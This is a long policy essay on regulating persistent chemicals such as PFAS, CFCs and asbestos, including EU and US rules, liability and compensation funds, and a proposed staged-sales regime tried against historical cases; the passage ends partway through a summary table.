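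The replacements for CFCs also solved one problem at a time. Over a century, a tonne of the coolant CFC-12 causes roughly 10,000 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide. HFC-134a, which replaced it in car air conditioners, causes about 1,400 times as much, and the newer HFO-1234yf causes about as much as carbon dioxide. But nearly all HFO-1234yf turns into the persistent chemical trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) in the air, compared with 7% to 20% of HFC-134a.

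HFCs were therefore better than CFCs for both ozone and climate, and calling that switch a simple mistake would be unfair. TFA may prove harder to deal with. Halleux (2026) reports in *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that waterworks can remove TFA only by reverse osmosis, which is expensive and wastes water. In June 2026 ECHA's risk committee recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction.

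### Close variants could become cheap to find

Generative design could make regrettable substitution easier. A company that loses a molecule to a restriction already knows which properties its product needs, and it could use a model to search for unrestricted molecules with those properties. Because the models learn from known structures, many of the results would probably be close relatives of the original. This is an inference from how the models work, and companies are not known to have done it.

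A molecule with five positions that can each hold any of ten groups of atoms has 100,000 possible versions. If one in 1,000 worked as well as the restricted molecule, the company would have 100 possible replacements. Chemists could always have drawn these structures, but they could not easily predict which ones would work.

The company could also use the same tools to find a quite different substance. For instance, if it excluded every molecule with a carbon-fluorine bond, the search could not produce another PFAS. But it has little reason to do that if the law forbids only one molecule.

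### One substance or a whole family

A class restriction covers a whole family of related substances. The EU's proposed restriction on PFAS, for example, defines the family by structure. With a few exceptions, it covers any substance with at least one carbon atom that carries two or three fluorine atoms and no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. It would therefore apply to a new PFAS from the first day of sale, even if nobody had tested it.

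Restricting substances individually is far slower. The European Commission adopted 11 restrictions under REACH between 2022 and July 2026, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). At that pace, restricting 10,000 PFAS one by one would take about 4,000 years. Scientists also have health data on fewer than 50 PFAS, Halleux writes, so authorities could not make a separate case against most of the others.

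The main objection to restricting a whole class of chemicals is that related chemicals can behave very differently. The dioxin TCDD, for example, is far more toxic than its chlorine-free version. A class restriction is therefore easiest to defend when the shared feature is the reason for concern. The PFAS in the EU proposal vary in toxicity, but all of them either persist in the environment or break down into something that does.

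Companies could also design molecules that fall just outside the legal definition. Authorities would then have to check whether those molecules also persist, but they would be watching one boundary instead of thousands of separate substances.

### The EU's proposed PFAS restriction

Authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden wrote the proposal. Two ECHA committees have assessed it, one for risks and one for costs and benefits.

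| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | The five authorities announce their plan |
| January 2023 | They submit the proposal to ECHA |
| 2023 | A six-month consultation draws about 5,600 comments |
| Mid-2025 | The authorities publish a revised version |
| March 2026 | The risk committee adopts its final opinion and the economic committee agrees on a draft |
| 19 November 2026 | The economic committee adopts its final opinion |

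ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026) reports that ECHA is due to send both opinions to the Commission before the end of the year. The Commission will then draft the law, which needs votes in favour from at least 55% of EU countries, with 65% of the population. The European Parliament and the Council can still object after that. The legislation is expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026).

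The proposal would ban making, selling and using PFAS after 18 months, with exemptions that mostly last a further 5 or 12 years. If the law entered into force at the end of 2027, the ban would begin in mid-2029 and the 12-year exemptions would end in mid-2041, 20 years after the authorities announced their plan.

The two committees disagreed about these exemptions. According to White & Case's *Europe's PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026), the risk committee wanted a nearly complete ban. It treated any release of PFAS as a risk because it considered no level of exposure reliably safe. It supported only a few exemptions, all for protective equipment such as emergency workers' clothing.

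In its March draft, the economic committee accepted many more exceptions, including for most medical devices and several uses in electronics and semiconductors. It also called the choice of 5 and 12 years rather arbitrary. Its final opinion supports a ban with justified exceptions.

The risk committee estimated that a full ban would prevent 96% of emissions over 30 years, or about 3.3 million tonnes. With the proposed exemptions (derogations), the ban would prevent 76%, so the remaining emissions would be six times as large (24% instead of 4%). The exemptions for protective equipment would add about 5,900 tonnes, less than 1% of the 700,000 tonnes that all the exemptions would add. Total emissions therefore depend more on which uses are exempt than on the number of exemptions.

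Companies argue that a broad ban would disrupt supply chains and could limit access to medicines and clean technology. They also asked for an exemption for fluoropolymers, the solid plastics used in non-stick pans and seals, because there is little evidence that these move through the environment or build up in animals. Both committees refused. The risk committee pointed out that factories release other PFAS when making fluoropolymers and that waste can break into tiny particles.

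Environmental groups want few exemptions from a PFAS restriction, with strict time limits, according to the EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026). Supporters of a broad ban can also point to the cost of inaction. A Commission study estimated that PFAS pollution and its health effects would cost Europe at least €440 billion by mid-century, according to Weizman's *Forever chemicals to cost Europe half a trillion euros by 2050* (2026).

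Both sides have a reasonable case for some uses. A pacemaker contains little PFAS and has no easy replacement for it, whereas cosmetics companies already have alternatives. The hardest cases are large uses that nobody has examined closely. According to ECHA (2026), its committees did not evaluate in detail eight sectors added in the revised version, including machinery, seals and military uses. In its March draft, the economic committee recommended exempting those sectors until somebody had assessed them.

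A restriction also needs enforcement. A third of EU countries carry out no checks on existing PFAS restrictions under chemicals law, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026).

### Which uses are essential?

The essential-use test is a way to choose exemptions. It comes from the Montreal Protocol, whose members agreed in 1992 that a use of an ozone-depleting substance was essential only if it was necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and if there was no acceptable alternative. Asthma inhalers containing CFCs passed the test for years, until companies developed other propellants.

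In 2020 the Commission promised to end all non-essential uses of PFAS, and in 2024 it published general criteria for essential use. But in its July 2025 plan for the chemical industry, it said only that it would consider banning consumer uses such as cosmetics and outdoor clothing. Industrial uses in health, defence, semiconductors and other strategic sectors could continue until acceptable substitutes exist. Halleux describes this as a shift from the 2020 promise.

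Industry groups have objected that officials should not ban a safe use just because they consider it unimportant, and would prefer them to assess the risk of each use. Supporters reply that assessing each use takes too long, and that even a small release of a very persistent substance adds to a stock that nobody can remove.

The test also requires judgements that science cannot settle. The economic committee concluded that an exemption for plastic strings on professional musicians' instruments "could be justified", but that the decision depended on how much policymakers valued culture.

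Even so, the test could save authorities a lot of work. They would not need to calculate the risk from PFAS in lipstick before banning that use, and could spend the time on uses where a ban might do real harm.

### Listing under the Stockholm Convention

A persistent substance can cross borders, so one country's ban may not be enough. Under the Stockholm Convention, any member country can propose a substance for worldwide control. A committee of 31 experts checks whether it persists, accumulates, travels long distances and does harm. The committee then assesses the risk more fully and considers possible controls. Member countries make the final decision at a conference that meets every two years.

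| Substance | Proposed | Listed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOS | 2005 | 2009 | 4 years |
| PFOA | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| PFHxS, another PFAS | 2017 | 2022 | 5 years |
| Long-chain PFCAs, a group of PFAS | 2021 | 2025 | 4 years |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2006 | 2017 | 11 years |

A listing therefore typically takes four or five years from the date of the proposal, and the rules usually take effect about a year later. This is fairly quick for a global agreement, but it leaves out the time before the proposal. Scientists had found PFOS in wildlife around the world by 2001, eight years before its listing. Many listings also allow exemptions, and the United States has never ratified the treaty.

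The criteria suit substances like PCBs, which collect in animals, but are poorly suited to TFA, which spreads mainly through water. A country that proposed restricting TFA could find it harder to show that the chemical meets the accumulation test than to show that it is everywhere.

### A faster US method for reviewing old chemicals

EPA is trying to speed up its reviews of chemicals already on sale. It has more than two dozen under way and has not finished any by its legal deadline, according to *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* (Borst, 2026). In June, the group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility released an internal EPA training video in which Anna Lowit, a senior science adviser, told staff to study a chemical "until the answer is affirmative" and "when it passes, stop".

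Assessors often begin with a rough estimate that deliberately exaggerates exposure. This can be a sensible way to save time, because if a chemical looks safe even then, a more detailed study would probably add little.

If staff respond to a failed result by refining the analysis until the chemical passes, they are more likely to clear a harmful chemical. Suppose a harmful chemical has a 10% chance of wrongly passing each analysis. If staff ran up to five independent analyses and stopped at the first pass, the chemical would have a 41% chance of being cleared. The increase would be smaller in practice because real analyses share data.

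A favorable safety review may also become outdated as a persistent chemical builds up. Once EPA finds that a use poses no unreasonable risk, US states generally cannot add their own restrictions on that use. A mistaken finding could therefore prevent states from restricting a harmful use that EPA missed.

### Why the threat of lawsuits deters weakly

Restricting a substance limits future damage but does not cover the cost of damage already done. In principle, liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, should cover that cost and make companies careful. But when harm is delayed and diffuse, a company can expect to pay only a small part of the cost.

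Suppose a company's additive will do €1 billion of damage in 30 years. The company discounts future costs at 7% a year, so it values that sum at €131 million today. If there is a 30% chance that anyone will trace the damage to the company, and a 50% chance that the company will still be able to pay, its expected cost falls to about €20 million. The company would lose money by spending €30 million on a safer design, even if that prevented all the damage.

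Courts also struggle with harms that have several causes. In the earlier example, a substance raised the share of people with a disease from 10% to 10.2%. Of every 102 exposed patients, 100 would have fallen ill anyway. Each patient could show only a 2% chance that the substance was to blame, far below the "more likely than not" standard. All of them could lose in court, and the company would pay nothing for 100,000 extra cases of the disease.

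Judges have sometimes relaxed the rules. Many women harmed by DES could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. The women no longer had to identify the maker, but this helped them only because scientists had already established that DES caused cancer.

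Time limits can block claims too. A new EU directive on defective products, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, extends the usual ten-year limit to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. That would help many patients, but 25 years is well short of the average latency of mesothelioma.

### Companies that sell only designs

AI may make these problems worse by allowing small companies to design substances without making them. Suppose a company with 20 employees licenses the additive to paint manufacturers, earns €10 million in royalties, pays them to its shareholders and closes after 15 years. When the damage appears 15 years later, the company no longer exists to be sued. The shareholders would normally keep their money, because the law limits their losses to what they invested.

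Injured people would usually sue the manufacturers instead. A large chemical company that bought the licence would therefore have a reason to demand good safety data from the designer. That protection is weaker if the designer licenses the additive to many small manufacturers, or if a large company sets up a subsidiary with few assets to make the additive.

The designer may also know things the manufacturers do not, such as whether its model predicted that the additive would persist. A designer that faces little liability has less reason to investigate a worrying prediction or pass it on.

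### What PFAS makers have paid

The largest settlements so far have mostly paid for water treatment.

| Date | Who agreed to pay | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | DuPont and Chemours | $671 million | About 3,550 injury claims near a plant in West Virginia |
| 2018 | 3M | $850 million | Drinking water and natural resources in Minnesota |
| 2022 | 3M | €571 million | Pollution around its factory in Flanders |
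| 2023 | 3M | $10.3 billion to $12.5 billion by 2036 | US public water systems |
| 2023 | Chemours, DuPont and Corteva | $1.19 billion | US public water systems |
| 2024 | Tyco and BASF | $1.07 billion | US public water systems |
| 2025 | Chemours, DuPont and Corteva | $875 million over 25 years, plus clean-up work | Pollution in New Jersey |

The injury claims succeeded because of an unusual earlier deal. In 2004 DuPont agreed to fund an independent panel of scientists and not to dispute in court that PFOA could cause any disease the panel linked to it. The panel studied about 69,000 people living near the plant, and by 2012 it had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases. Few communities have such detailed evidence. Even with it, patients still had to show that PFOA had caused their own illness.

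The 2023 settlements also came late, more than 50 years after the companies' early PFAS studies. The four settlements with US water systems total at least $12.5 billion. EPA estimated that meeting its 2024 drinking-water limits would cost about $1.5 billion a year, so the money would cover roughly eight years of those costs, before subtracting lawyers' fees.

Some companies cannot pay for the damage. Kidde-Fenwal, which made firefighting foam, filed for bankruptcy in 2023 after thousands of PFAS lawsuits. Halleux writes that the costs usually fall on water companies, local authorities, governments and citizens. She also cites an estimate that removing all the PFAS released in one year would cost more than the world's annual economic output, so no settlement could pay for a full clean-up.

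### The record of asbestos trusts

Compensation can fall far short when most victims come forward after the companies have failed, as happened with asbestos. Johns-Manville, the largest US asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. A trust took over its asbestos claims in 1988 but soon ran short of money, because far more people had fallen ill than its planners expected. For years it has paid only a small fraction of each claim's agreed value. At a rate of 5.1%, it pays $17,850 on a mesothelioma claim valued at $350,000.

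Dozens of other companies followed. By 2011 there were 60 asbestos trusts with about $37 billion in assets, according to GAO. They had paid $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims, an average of about $5,300 per claim, though one patient can claim from several trusts. The trusts pay people faster than a court would and keep some money for future patients, but they can pay out only what was left when each company failed.

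### Collecting the money before the harm

Financial security is money, insurance or a bond that a company arranges before it sells a product, to pay for damage the product may cause later. It protects victims if the company fails. It can also encourage companies to be careful if riskier products cost more to cover.

US coal companies have had to post bonds since 1977. If a company abandons a mine without restoring the land, the state can use the bond to restore it. A bond for a new molecule would be harder to set, because engineers can estimate the cost of filling in a mine but nobody knows what the molecule will do. A small bond would leave most of the damage unpaid, while a large one could keep small companies with safer products out of the market. If the harm took 40 years to appear, the regulator would also have to hold the money that long. A company that could have earned 7% a year on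 a €20 million bond would lose €1.4 million each year.

After thalidomide, Germany made cover for injuries from medicines compulsory. Drug companies must arrange insurance or a bank guarantee, up to €120 million for a single drug. An insurer that had to cover the paint additive would have good reason to ask about its half-life and set its premium accordingly. But insurers dislike risks they cannot price, and Halleux reports that they increasingly exclude PFAS from their policies. If no insurer would cover a new substance, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban. Yearly policies may also end long before the first person falls ill.

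All the companies in a sector pay into an industry fund, so victims do not have to identify the one responsible. Japan created such a fund in 1973. It charged factories according to their sulphur dioxide emissions, and people with asthma or bronchitis in designated polluted areas could receive payments without proving what had caused their illness. That makes a fund well suited to diffuse harm. But companies complained that they were paying for illnesses that air pollution had not caused, especially as claims grew while pollution fell. The government stopped accepting new patients in 1988.

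A fund can also weaken companies' incentive to be careful, because a company that makes a safe product may pay as much as one that makes a dangerous product. Basing the charge on releases helps. France, for example, now charges industrial sites €100 for every 100 grams of PFAS they discharge into water. But inspectors can measure releases only at a pipe. For an additive that washes off thousands of buildings, the government would have to charge for each tonne sold.

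Politicians can also let a fund run down. From 1980 the United States taxed oil and chemicals to help clean up abandoned waste sites under its Superfund programme. Congress let the taxes expire in 1995 and did not bring back the tax on chemicals until 2022. In the meantime, taxpayers paid for much of the cleanup at sites where no responsible company could be made to pay.

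## A regime for many more new substances, tried on past cases

Regulators could let companies start selling a new substance in small amounts within about two months, and allow larger amounts only as evidence arrives. Together with six other measures, this would cost roughly a fifth as much as putting every new substance through the EU's top tier of tests. Applied to past cases, these rules would have flagged CFCs and PFAS before their first sale. They would have revealed the dangers of DES only after patients fell ill, and those of the tyre additive and the cattle drug only after animals died.

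### The seven parts

Nobody has published the whole package. Researchers have proposed some of its parts, and governments already use others in a limited form. The combination, its thresholds and its prices are illustrative. The last column shows where the package goes further than existing proposals and laws.

| Part | Who proposed or uses something similar | What the combination adds |
|---|---|---|
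| Persistence check at entry | Cousins and colleagues; Japan's 1973 law | No exemption for small volumes |
| Sales limits that rise in steps | REACH's tonnage tiers; EPA's orders for new chemicals | Limits cover all companies together and are lower for persistent substances |
| Reference sample and spectrum | Muir and colleagues, who want makers to supply standards | The company lodges both before the first sale |
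| Independent testing | Coria and colleagues | Companies pay through fees, and the regulator picks the laboratory |
| Watchlists | Coria and colleagues | Certain warning signs freeze sales automatically |
| Review by class | The five authorities behind the EU's PFAS proposal | Regulators group new substances from the start |
| Financial security | US coal bonds; German cover for medicines | Companies pay in advance for persistent substances |

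**Persistence check.** Every company would run a 28-day breakdown test before first selling a new substance. If the substance failed, the company would have to measure its half-life before selling more than 100 kilograms a year. Cousins and colleagues quote a 1977 warning that a build-up of persistent materials could become "entirely out of control", but the Marine Conservation Society (2023) reported that there was still no regulation restricting a chemical for persistence alone.

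Cousins and colleagues expect their approach to affect only a small share of carbon-based chemicals. They exclude polymers, metals and minerals, because sand and concrete also last a very long time. For a new crystal, a more useful entry test would measure which metals it releases into water.

**Sales limits.** The limits below apply to the yearly sales of all companies together.

| Step | Evidence needed | Limit if the substance breaks down quickly | Limit if it fails the breakdown test |
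|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28-day breakdown test, computer predictions, sample and spectrum | 1 tonne | 100 kilograms |
| 2 | Short-term toxicity, breakdown products, half-life if it failed the first test | 10 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| 3 | Accumulation, longer animal studies, two years of monitoring | 100 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| 4 | Long-term studies, five more years of monitoring | No fixed limit | Set by a cap on the total stock |

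The cap in the last step follows from the earlier equation for a persistent substance. If regulators want the stock in the environment to stay below M, and the half-life is T years, the most that companies can release each year is:

E = 0.693 × M / T

With a cap of 500 tonnes, companies could release about 17 tonnes a year of a substance with a half-life of 20 years, but only about 350 kilograms a year if the half-life were 1,000 years. A company could sell more than this if it showed that the substance stayed in sealed equipment and was destroyed afterwards.

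Suppose a company sells 1 tonne a year of a substance with a 20-year half-life for two years, then 10 tonnes a year for five years, and all of it escapes into the environment. If scientists discover harm at the end of the seventh year, about 48 tonnes will remain there. If the company had sold 100 tonnes a year from the start, the figure would be about 620 tonnes. The steps would limit the harm much less if the disease took 20 years to appear, because a substance could pass all of them before the first patient fell ill.

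American law already allows something similar. According to EPA's *Exposure-Based Policy under Section 5 of TSCA*, the agency can restrict a new substance while a company produces data on it if the substance may be dangerous, or if companies expect to make a lot of it and exposure or releases could be substantial. But EPA loosened its rules for small volumes in the 1990s, when it raised the limit for the low-volume exemption from 1,000 to 10,000 kilograms a year.

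**Samples and spectra.** The company would give a public laboratory a pure sample of the substance and its mass spectrum, along with spectra of the compounds it turns into when exposed to sunlight, ozone or microbes. The laboratory could then match an unknown signal from a river to these spectra without publishing the recipe. Some samples would spoil in storage, so the company would have to replace them for as long as it sold the product.

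**Independent testing.** Coria and colleagues suggest that regulators commission tests themselves and that public money be used to repeat companies' key studies. If the regulator audited one in five substances, chosen at random, a company with ten products would have an 89% chance of at least one audit. Coria and colleagues note that the standard tests look for effects chosen in advance. A laboratory that only repeated those tests would miss the same effects again, so auditors should be free to use other methods.

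The regulator would also need to know which studies a company had started. Since 2021, companies have had to notify the European Food Safety Authority of studies they plan for an application. If they leave out a notified study without a good reason, the authority can reject the application or delay it by six months. Coria and colleagues found little evidence so far on whether these rules have made companies' data more complete.

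**Watchlists.** Coria and colleagues describe a watchlist whose substances would face extra reporting, monitoring or temporary restrictions. They also suggest tracking patents, publications and production volumes to find chemical families that are growing quickly. Automatic triggers would stop sales from growing if, for example, concentrations doubled within three years at a tenth of monitoring sites, or if an unusual illness appeared among workers. A mass death of wildlife would start a search for the cause. With 200 substances on the list and a 5% yearly chance of a false alarm for each, regulators would have to investigate about ten false alarms a year, or about 100 if the list grew tenfold.

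Under **review by class**, a regulator would review a chemical family once and then check only how each new member differs. If submissions rose tenfold, four in five belonged to families the regulator already knew, and each of those took a tenth of the usual work, the total workload would be 2.8 times today's. If only half belonged to known families, it would be 5.5 times today's.

Before each sale of a persistent substance, the company would pay €100 per kilogram into a reserve for later damage. France charges ten times as much per kilogram of PFAS discharged into water. The reserve would probably not cover a disaster, but it would still be available if the company closed.

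### What the package would cost

The estimates below start from 400 notifications a year, close to the number EPA received in fiscal 2025. An EPA official quoted in the National Academies' *Identifying and Reducing Environmental Health Risks of Chemicals in Our Society* (2014) said that companies sell only about half of the new chemicals they notify EPA about, so the later steps apply to 200 substances. The assumed prices are €5,000 for a breakdown test, €150,000 for measuring a half-life, €500,000 for the tests at higher steps and €50,000 for a full review.

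| Part | Who runs it | Cost at 400 notifications a year | Cost at 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence check | Companies' laboratories | €17 million | €170 million |
| Tests for higher sales limits | Companies' laboratories | €28 million | €280 million |
| Samples and spectra | A public laboratory | €0.4 million | €4 million |
| Independent testing | The regulator, through outside laboratories | €4 million | €40 million |
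| Watchlist monitoring at 500 sites | An environment agency | €2 million | €20 million |
| Reviews | The regulator | €20 million | €56 million |
| Financial security | A public fund | €10 million | €100 million |
| **Total** | | **about €81 million** | **about €670 million** |

The calculation assumes that half the substances fail the breakdown test and that 28% of those sold reach the higher steps, the same share as recent British registrations above 10 tonnes a year. It also assumes that first-year sales average 1 tonne per persistent substance. The monitoring and the payments into the fund recur every year, so their cost would grow as more substances came on the market.

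The package would cost about a fifth of the earlier estimate for the EU's top tier of tests at today's volume, and about a sixth at ten times that volume. It is cheaper mainly because most new substances never sell in large amounts, so they would not need the expensive studies.

Most of the costs rise in proportion to the number of substances, and companies would pay them as part of product development. Reviewers would be harder to find, because even with class review the regulator would need almost three times as many, and few people have the training.

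### Checks inside AI discovery

TSCA and REACH put duties on companies that make or import a substance, so a company that only designs molecules can stay outside both. Several checks could be made earlier.

| Point in the chain | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design by a model | Include persistence and toxicity in the search criteria | Relies on predictions, and nobody yet knows the volume or use |
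| Robotic laboratory | Run quick stability tests and save every spectrum | Samples are tiny, and most will never become products |
| Licence to a manufacturer | Require the designer to hand over all its safety predictions | The manufacturer may ignore them |
| First sale | Breakdown test and the first sales limit | The company has already spent money on development |

Mannan and colleagues' proposal to build life cycle assessment into the search for materials applies at the first of these points, as does the EU's voluntary "safe and sustainable by design" framework.

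A robotic laboratory running 12,000 experiments a week would produce about 620,000 samples a year, roughly 1,500 times the number of notifications EPA receives. Saving their spectra would cost little, because the instruments already analyse each sample. If a sample later became a commercial product, its spectrum would be ready to submit. The robots could also expose promising samples to ozone or strong light for a day. This could show that a new compound forms, though it would not give a half-life in a river.

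Duties on model developers would be harder to enforce. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot know what people will design with it. Developers could include a persistence prediction in the model's ordinary output, but users could switch it off. A duty on the company that designs a particular molecule would be more practical. If the company had to pass its predictions to every manufacturer that licensed the molecule, it could not withhold a bad one, though it could still avoid running the prediction. Regulators could prevent this by requiring a prediction at the first step, as the package does.

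### The EU's planned Advanced Materials Act

The EU looked likely to pass a law that could have included such checks. The European Commission's call for evidence *Advanced Materials Act* (October 2025) described a binding regulation that the Commission planned to propose in the last quarter of 2026. The regulation would cover materials designed for new or better properties, including many that AI systems search for.

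RIVM (2026), the Dutch public health institute, wrote in June that the call for evidence on the plan paid too little attention to safety and that existing rules and test methods might not suit advanced materials. It asked for a clear legal description of these materials and for coordinated work on test methods. Nearly half of the 192 responses to the call came from businesses and their associations, which complained that products took too long to reach the market and blamed this partly on regulation.

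The Commission published a proposal for a recommendation on 18 November 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Materiales avanzados para Europa* (2026). The Council still has to adopt it, and governments do not have to follow EU recommendations. According to The Brussels Times' *EU aims for 20% boost in advanced materials leadership by 2035* (2026), the proposal sets three targets for 2035: 20% more investment in research, 20% more start-ups and growing companies, and 20% of projects on safer and more sustainable materials moving closer to use. None of these targets covers testing or monitoring.

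The emphasis on industry reflects a worry that Europe invents materials and others manufacture them. Euronews' *How the EU plans to win the advanced materials race by 2035* (2026) reports that the EU lags behind China and the United States in production despite €2.3 billion of investment. The proposal does invite governments to use AI to speed up testing as well as discovery, and to improve access to test facilities. They could respond by funding breakdown tests or better methods for crystals, but nothing obliges them to. The first review of progress is due by the end of 2028.

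### Objections and replies

**Safer products would arrive later.** History supports this worry. Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Catalyze a Safer and More Sustainable Chemical Industry* describes how the laws of the 1970s gave companies a reason to keep using old chemicals. Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, who advise chemical companies, argue that EPA's reviews under the 2016 amendments had the same effect. In February 2026 an industry coalition made a similar complaint about missed deadlines, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *The Coalition for Chemical Innovations Offers Four Principles to Guide Congress's Efforts*.

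Doa and Schweer, writing for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), say companies cause some of the delay because they often submit information late, so EPA has to redo its assessments. Under the package, a company could begin selling after a one-month test and a short check of its file. By comparison, most of the notices pending at EPA in May 2026 had waited more than a year.

The harder problem is that few investors will build a factory for 5,000 tonnes a year if the law may hold sales at 10 tonnes for several years. If a safer replacement would prevent €20 million of damage a year, a five-year delay could cost up to €100 million. Regulators could reduce this loss by letting a product start one step higher if it breaks down quickly and replaces a substance on the watchlist. They should also apply the tests to old chemicals. Denison argued for good information on most or all chemicals, so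 that people could choose safer ones with confidence.

Environmental groups may make the opposite complaint, that **sales would begin before anyone knows enough**. EDF's *Raising the bar for chemical safety will spur, not stifle, innovation* criticised a 2010 bill in Congress that would have let a new chemical stay on the market indefinitely unless it met certain criteria, such as high production. The package also allows sales before full testing, but its limits apply from the first day and rise only when the evidence arrives. For a potent hormone, even 100 kilograms could be too much, so an unfavourable computer prediction at the first step would have to be enough to stop a sale.

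Companies would gain little by moving production abroad if the limits applied to everything sold in a country, wherever it was made. The EU imports about 3.5 million tonnes of advanced materials a year and uses about 8.3 million, according to EUalive's *EU launches push to turn advanced materials research into industrial strength* (2026), so a rule for European factories alone would miss much of the supply. Customs officers would have to enforce the limits. National Law Review (2025) reports that the Commission planned to connect REACH to the EU's shared customs system.

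Imported goods are harder to check, because a customs officer cannot see which crystal is inside a battery. Exporters would have to declare new substances in their products, but some would not know what their suppliers had used. Import rules also would not protect a country from pollution that arrives by air. When foam makers in eastern China used CFC-11, it damaged the ozone layer regardless of where the foam was sold.

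**Companies would split their volumes.** REACH allows this because it counts each company's volume separately. A common limit for all sellers prevents it, and Japan already uses a national limit for low-volume substances. AI also makes it easier for a company to design 20 near-identical molecules and sell 1 tonne of each, so regulators would have to count closely related molecules together as well.

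Under a common limit, the first seller could use the whole allowance and keep its competitors out. Regulators could divide the allowance among the sellers and require them to share the cost of testing for the next step. Companies that register the same substance under REACH already share data.

**Agencies are too weak to run it.** EPA misses most of its deadlines, and about a quarter of its staff left in one year. The package partly allows for this, because a substance stays at its current step if the regulator does nothing. A backlog would slow growth without completely blocking new products or releasing them without limits. Companies would then have a reason to support better funding. The Coalition for Chemical Innovations already asks for it, and National Law Review reports that in 2025 the Commission proposed a simpler way of financing the European Chemicals Agency.

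That reply assumes the agency is slow. A captured or badly frightened agency could approve every step on time. Random audits and published reasons for decisions would make such approvals easier to notice, but no rule can make officials act on the findings.

**With more money, existing US law would largely be enough for new industrial chemicals.** EPA can already order tests and tie them to volume, and it could group similar substances without waiting for Congress. But if Engler's account is right, EPA did not make more decisions after its funding rose in 2023. Governments would also need new laws or regulations to change the rules that let untested old chemicals stay on sale, exempt new substances inside imported goods, or allow a European company to sell 99 tonnes a year without normally measuring a half-life. The same is true of financial security. A government that could do only one thing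 should probably fund its agency first, because the other parts of the regime need staff to run them.

### How the regime would have handled six past cases

This trial applies the rules to each substance from its first sale, using only the instruments and knowledge available at the time. It treats DES and diclofenac as if the same rules covered medicines. It also assumes that officials obeyed the rules, which is optimistic because British officials ignored clear warnings about asbestos for decades.

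**Asbestos.** The persistence check would have been useless in 1879, because every mineral would have failed it. The first alarm would have come in 1898, the same year as the real warning, when a factory inspector reported lung injuries. But under this regime, the report would have automatically frozen sales and required a survey of the workers. Doctors could have done this survey then, because X-rays had been available since 1895 and the 1930 survey relied mainly on comparing years of work with signs of disease. Few workers had 20 years of exposure in 1898, so the results would have been weaker than in 1930, but they would have become much clearer within ten years.

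A financial security requirement might have provided a second warning. If the law had required insurance, North American insurers' refusal to insure asbestos workers could have stopped sales there by 1918. No measure in the package would have predicted mesothelioma, but reducing dust would still have prevented many cases.

**CFCs.** Manufacturers knew in the 1930s that CFCs hardly react with anything, so regulators could have marked them as persistent before the first sale. Nobody at the time could have measured how long the gases lasted in the air, and without that figure the regime would have limited sales for open uses such as aerosols to 100 kilograms a year or less. Sealed refrigerators could have used more. Companies eventually made a million tons of CFCs a year.

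The limit would have been hard to defend, because CFCs were safer to handle than the ammonia they replaced. It would have looked like a false positive for 40 years, and a government might well have given in to pressure to lift it.

If it had, the watchlist would have offered another chance. The electron capture detector, which senses tiny amounts of such gases, let chemists detect CFCs in the air. Cousins and colleagues date the first reports to between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. A freeze at that point would have come a few years before the 1974 prediction of ozone loss, and would not have required anyone to know that CFCs damage ozone.

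**PFAS.** PFOA would have failed a breakdown test at its launch around 1949, and its half-life would have been too long to measure. It would have wrongly appeared safe in the next check, because it accumulates very little in fish. Sales would still have stayed low unless the manufacturer kept it in closed equipment.

Blood tests could have provided a second warning. Researchers found a carbon-fluorine compound in human blood in 1968 and tentatively identified PFOA in 1976, according to Cousins and colleagues. A lodged sample could have let them confirm the identification, about 25 years before independent scientists began to study PFAS widely. By then regulators would also have had the companies' animal studies, if the rule on notifying studies had worked. Class review would have helped later, when GenX replaced PFOA.

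No part of the package would have given an early warning about DES. The drug left the body quickly, so it would have passed as a substance that does not persist. Sales limits would not have helped. If 5 million American mothers had taken 10 grams each over 30 years, sales would have averaged under 2 tonnes a year. The first evidence would still have come from doctors treating the mothers' daughters in Boston in 1971.

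A requirement to prove that a medicine works would have ended this use of DES after the 1953 trial, 18 years before it actually ended. Industrial chemicals face no equivalent requirement unless regulators ask whether a use is essential.

**6PPD-quinone.** The additive 6PPD reacts away quickly, so regulators would not have marked it as persistent. Its makers would have had to study what it turns into before selling more than a tonne, and ozone was an obvious choice for those tests because 6PPD works by reacting with it. Chemists in the 1960s may not have been able to identify the quinone. If they had, they would probably have tested it on common laboratory fish and missed its toxicity, since at least two such species survive it.

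The first alarm would therefore have been dead salmon in the 1990s. Researchers would still have faced a mixture of more than 2,000 chemicals, but they could have compared its contents with a spectrum of 6PPD's ozone products already on file. They might have found the cause some years before 2021.

**Diclofenac.** People had taken this painkiller for about 20 years when vets began giving it to cattle, so it would have passed most tests. A rule that treated use in cattle as new might have led an assessor to ask what eats dead cattle, but the assessor probably wouldn't have tested the drug on vultures.

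The bird's population fell by 99% in 15 years, halving about every two years and three months, so yearly counts could have set off an alarm by the mid-1990s. But few people count a bird that seems common. Even after an alarm, scientists would have had to investigate infections and pesticides first, as they did.

| Case | First part to raise an alarm | Earliest alarm | Actual public evidence | What could still have gone wrong |
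|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Watchlist, from sick workers | 1898 | 1898 | Cancer risk unknown for decades |
| CFCs | Persistence check | 1930s | 1974 | Pressure to lift a limit with no visible harm behind it |
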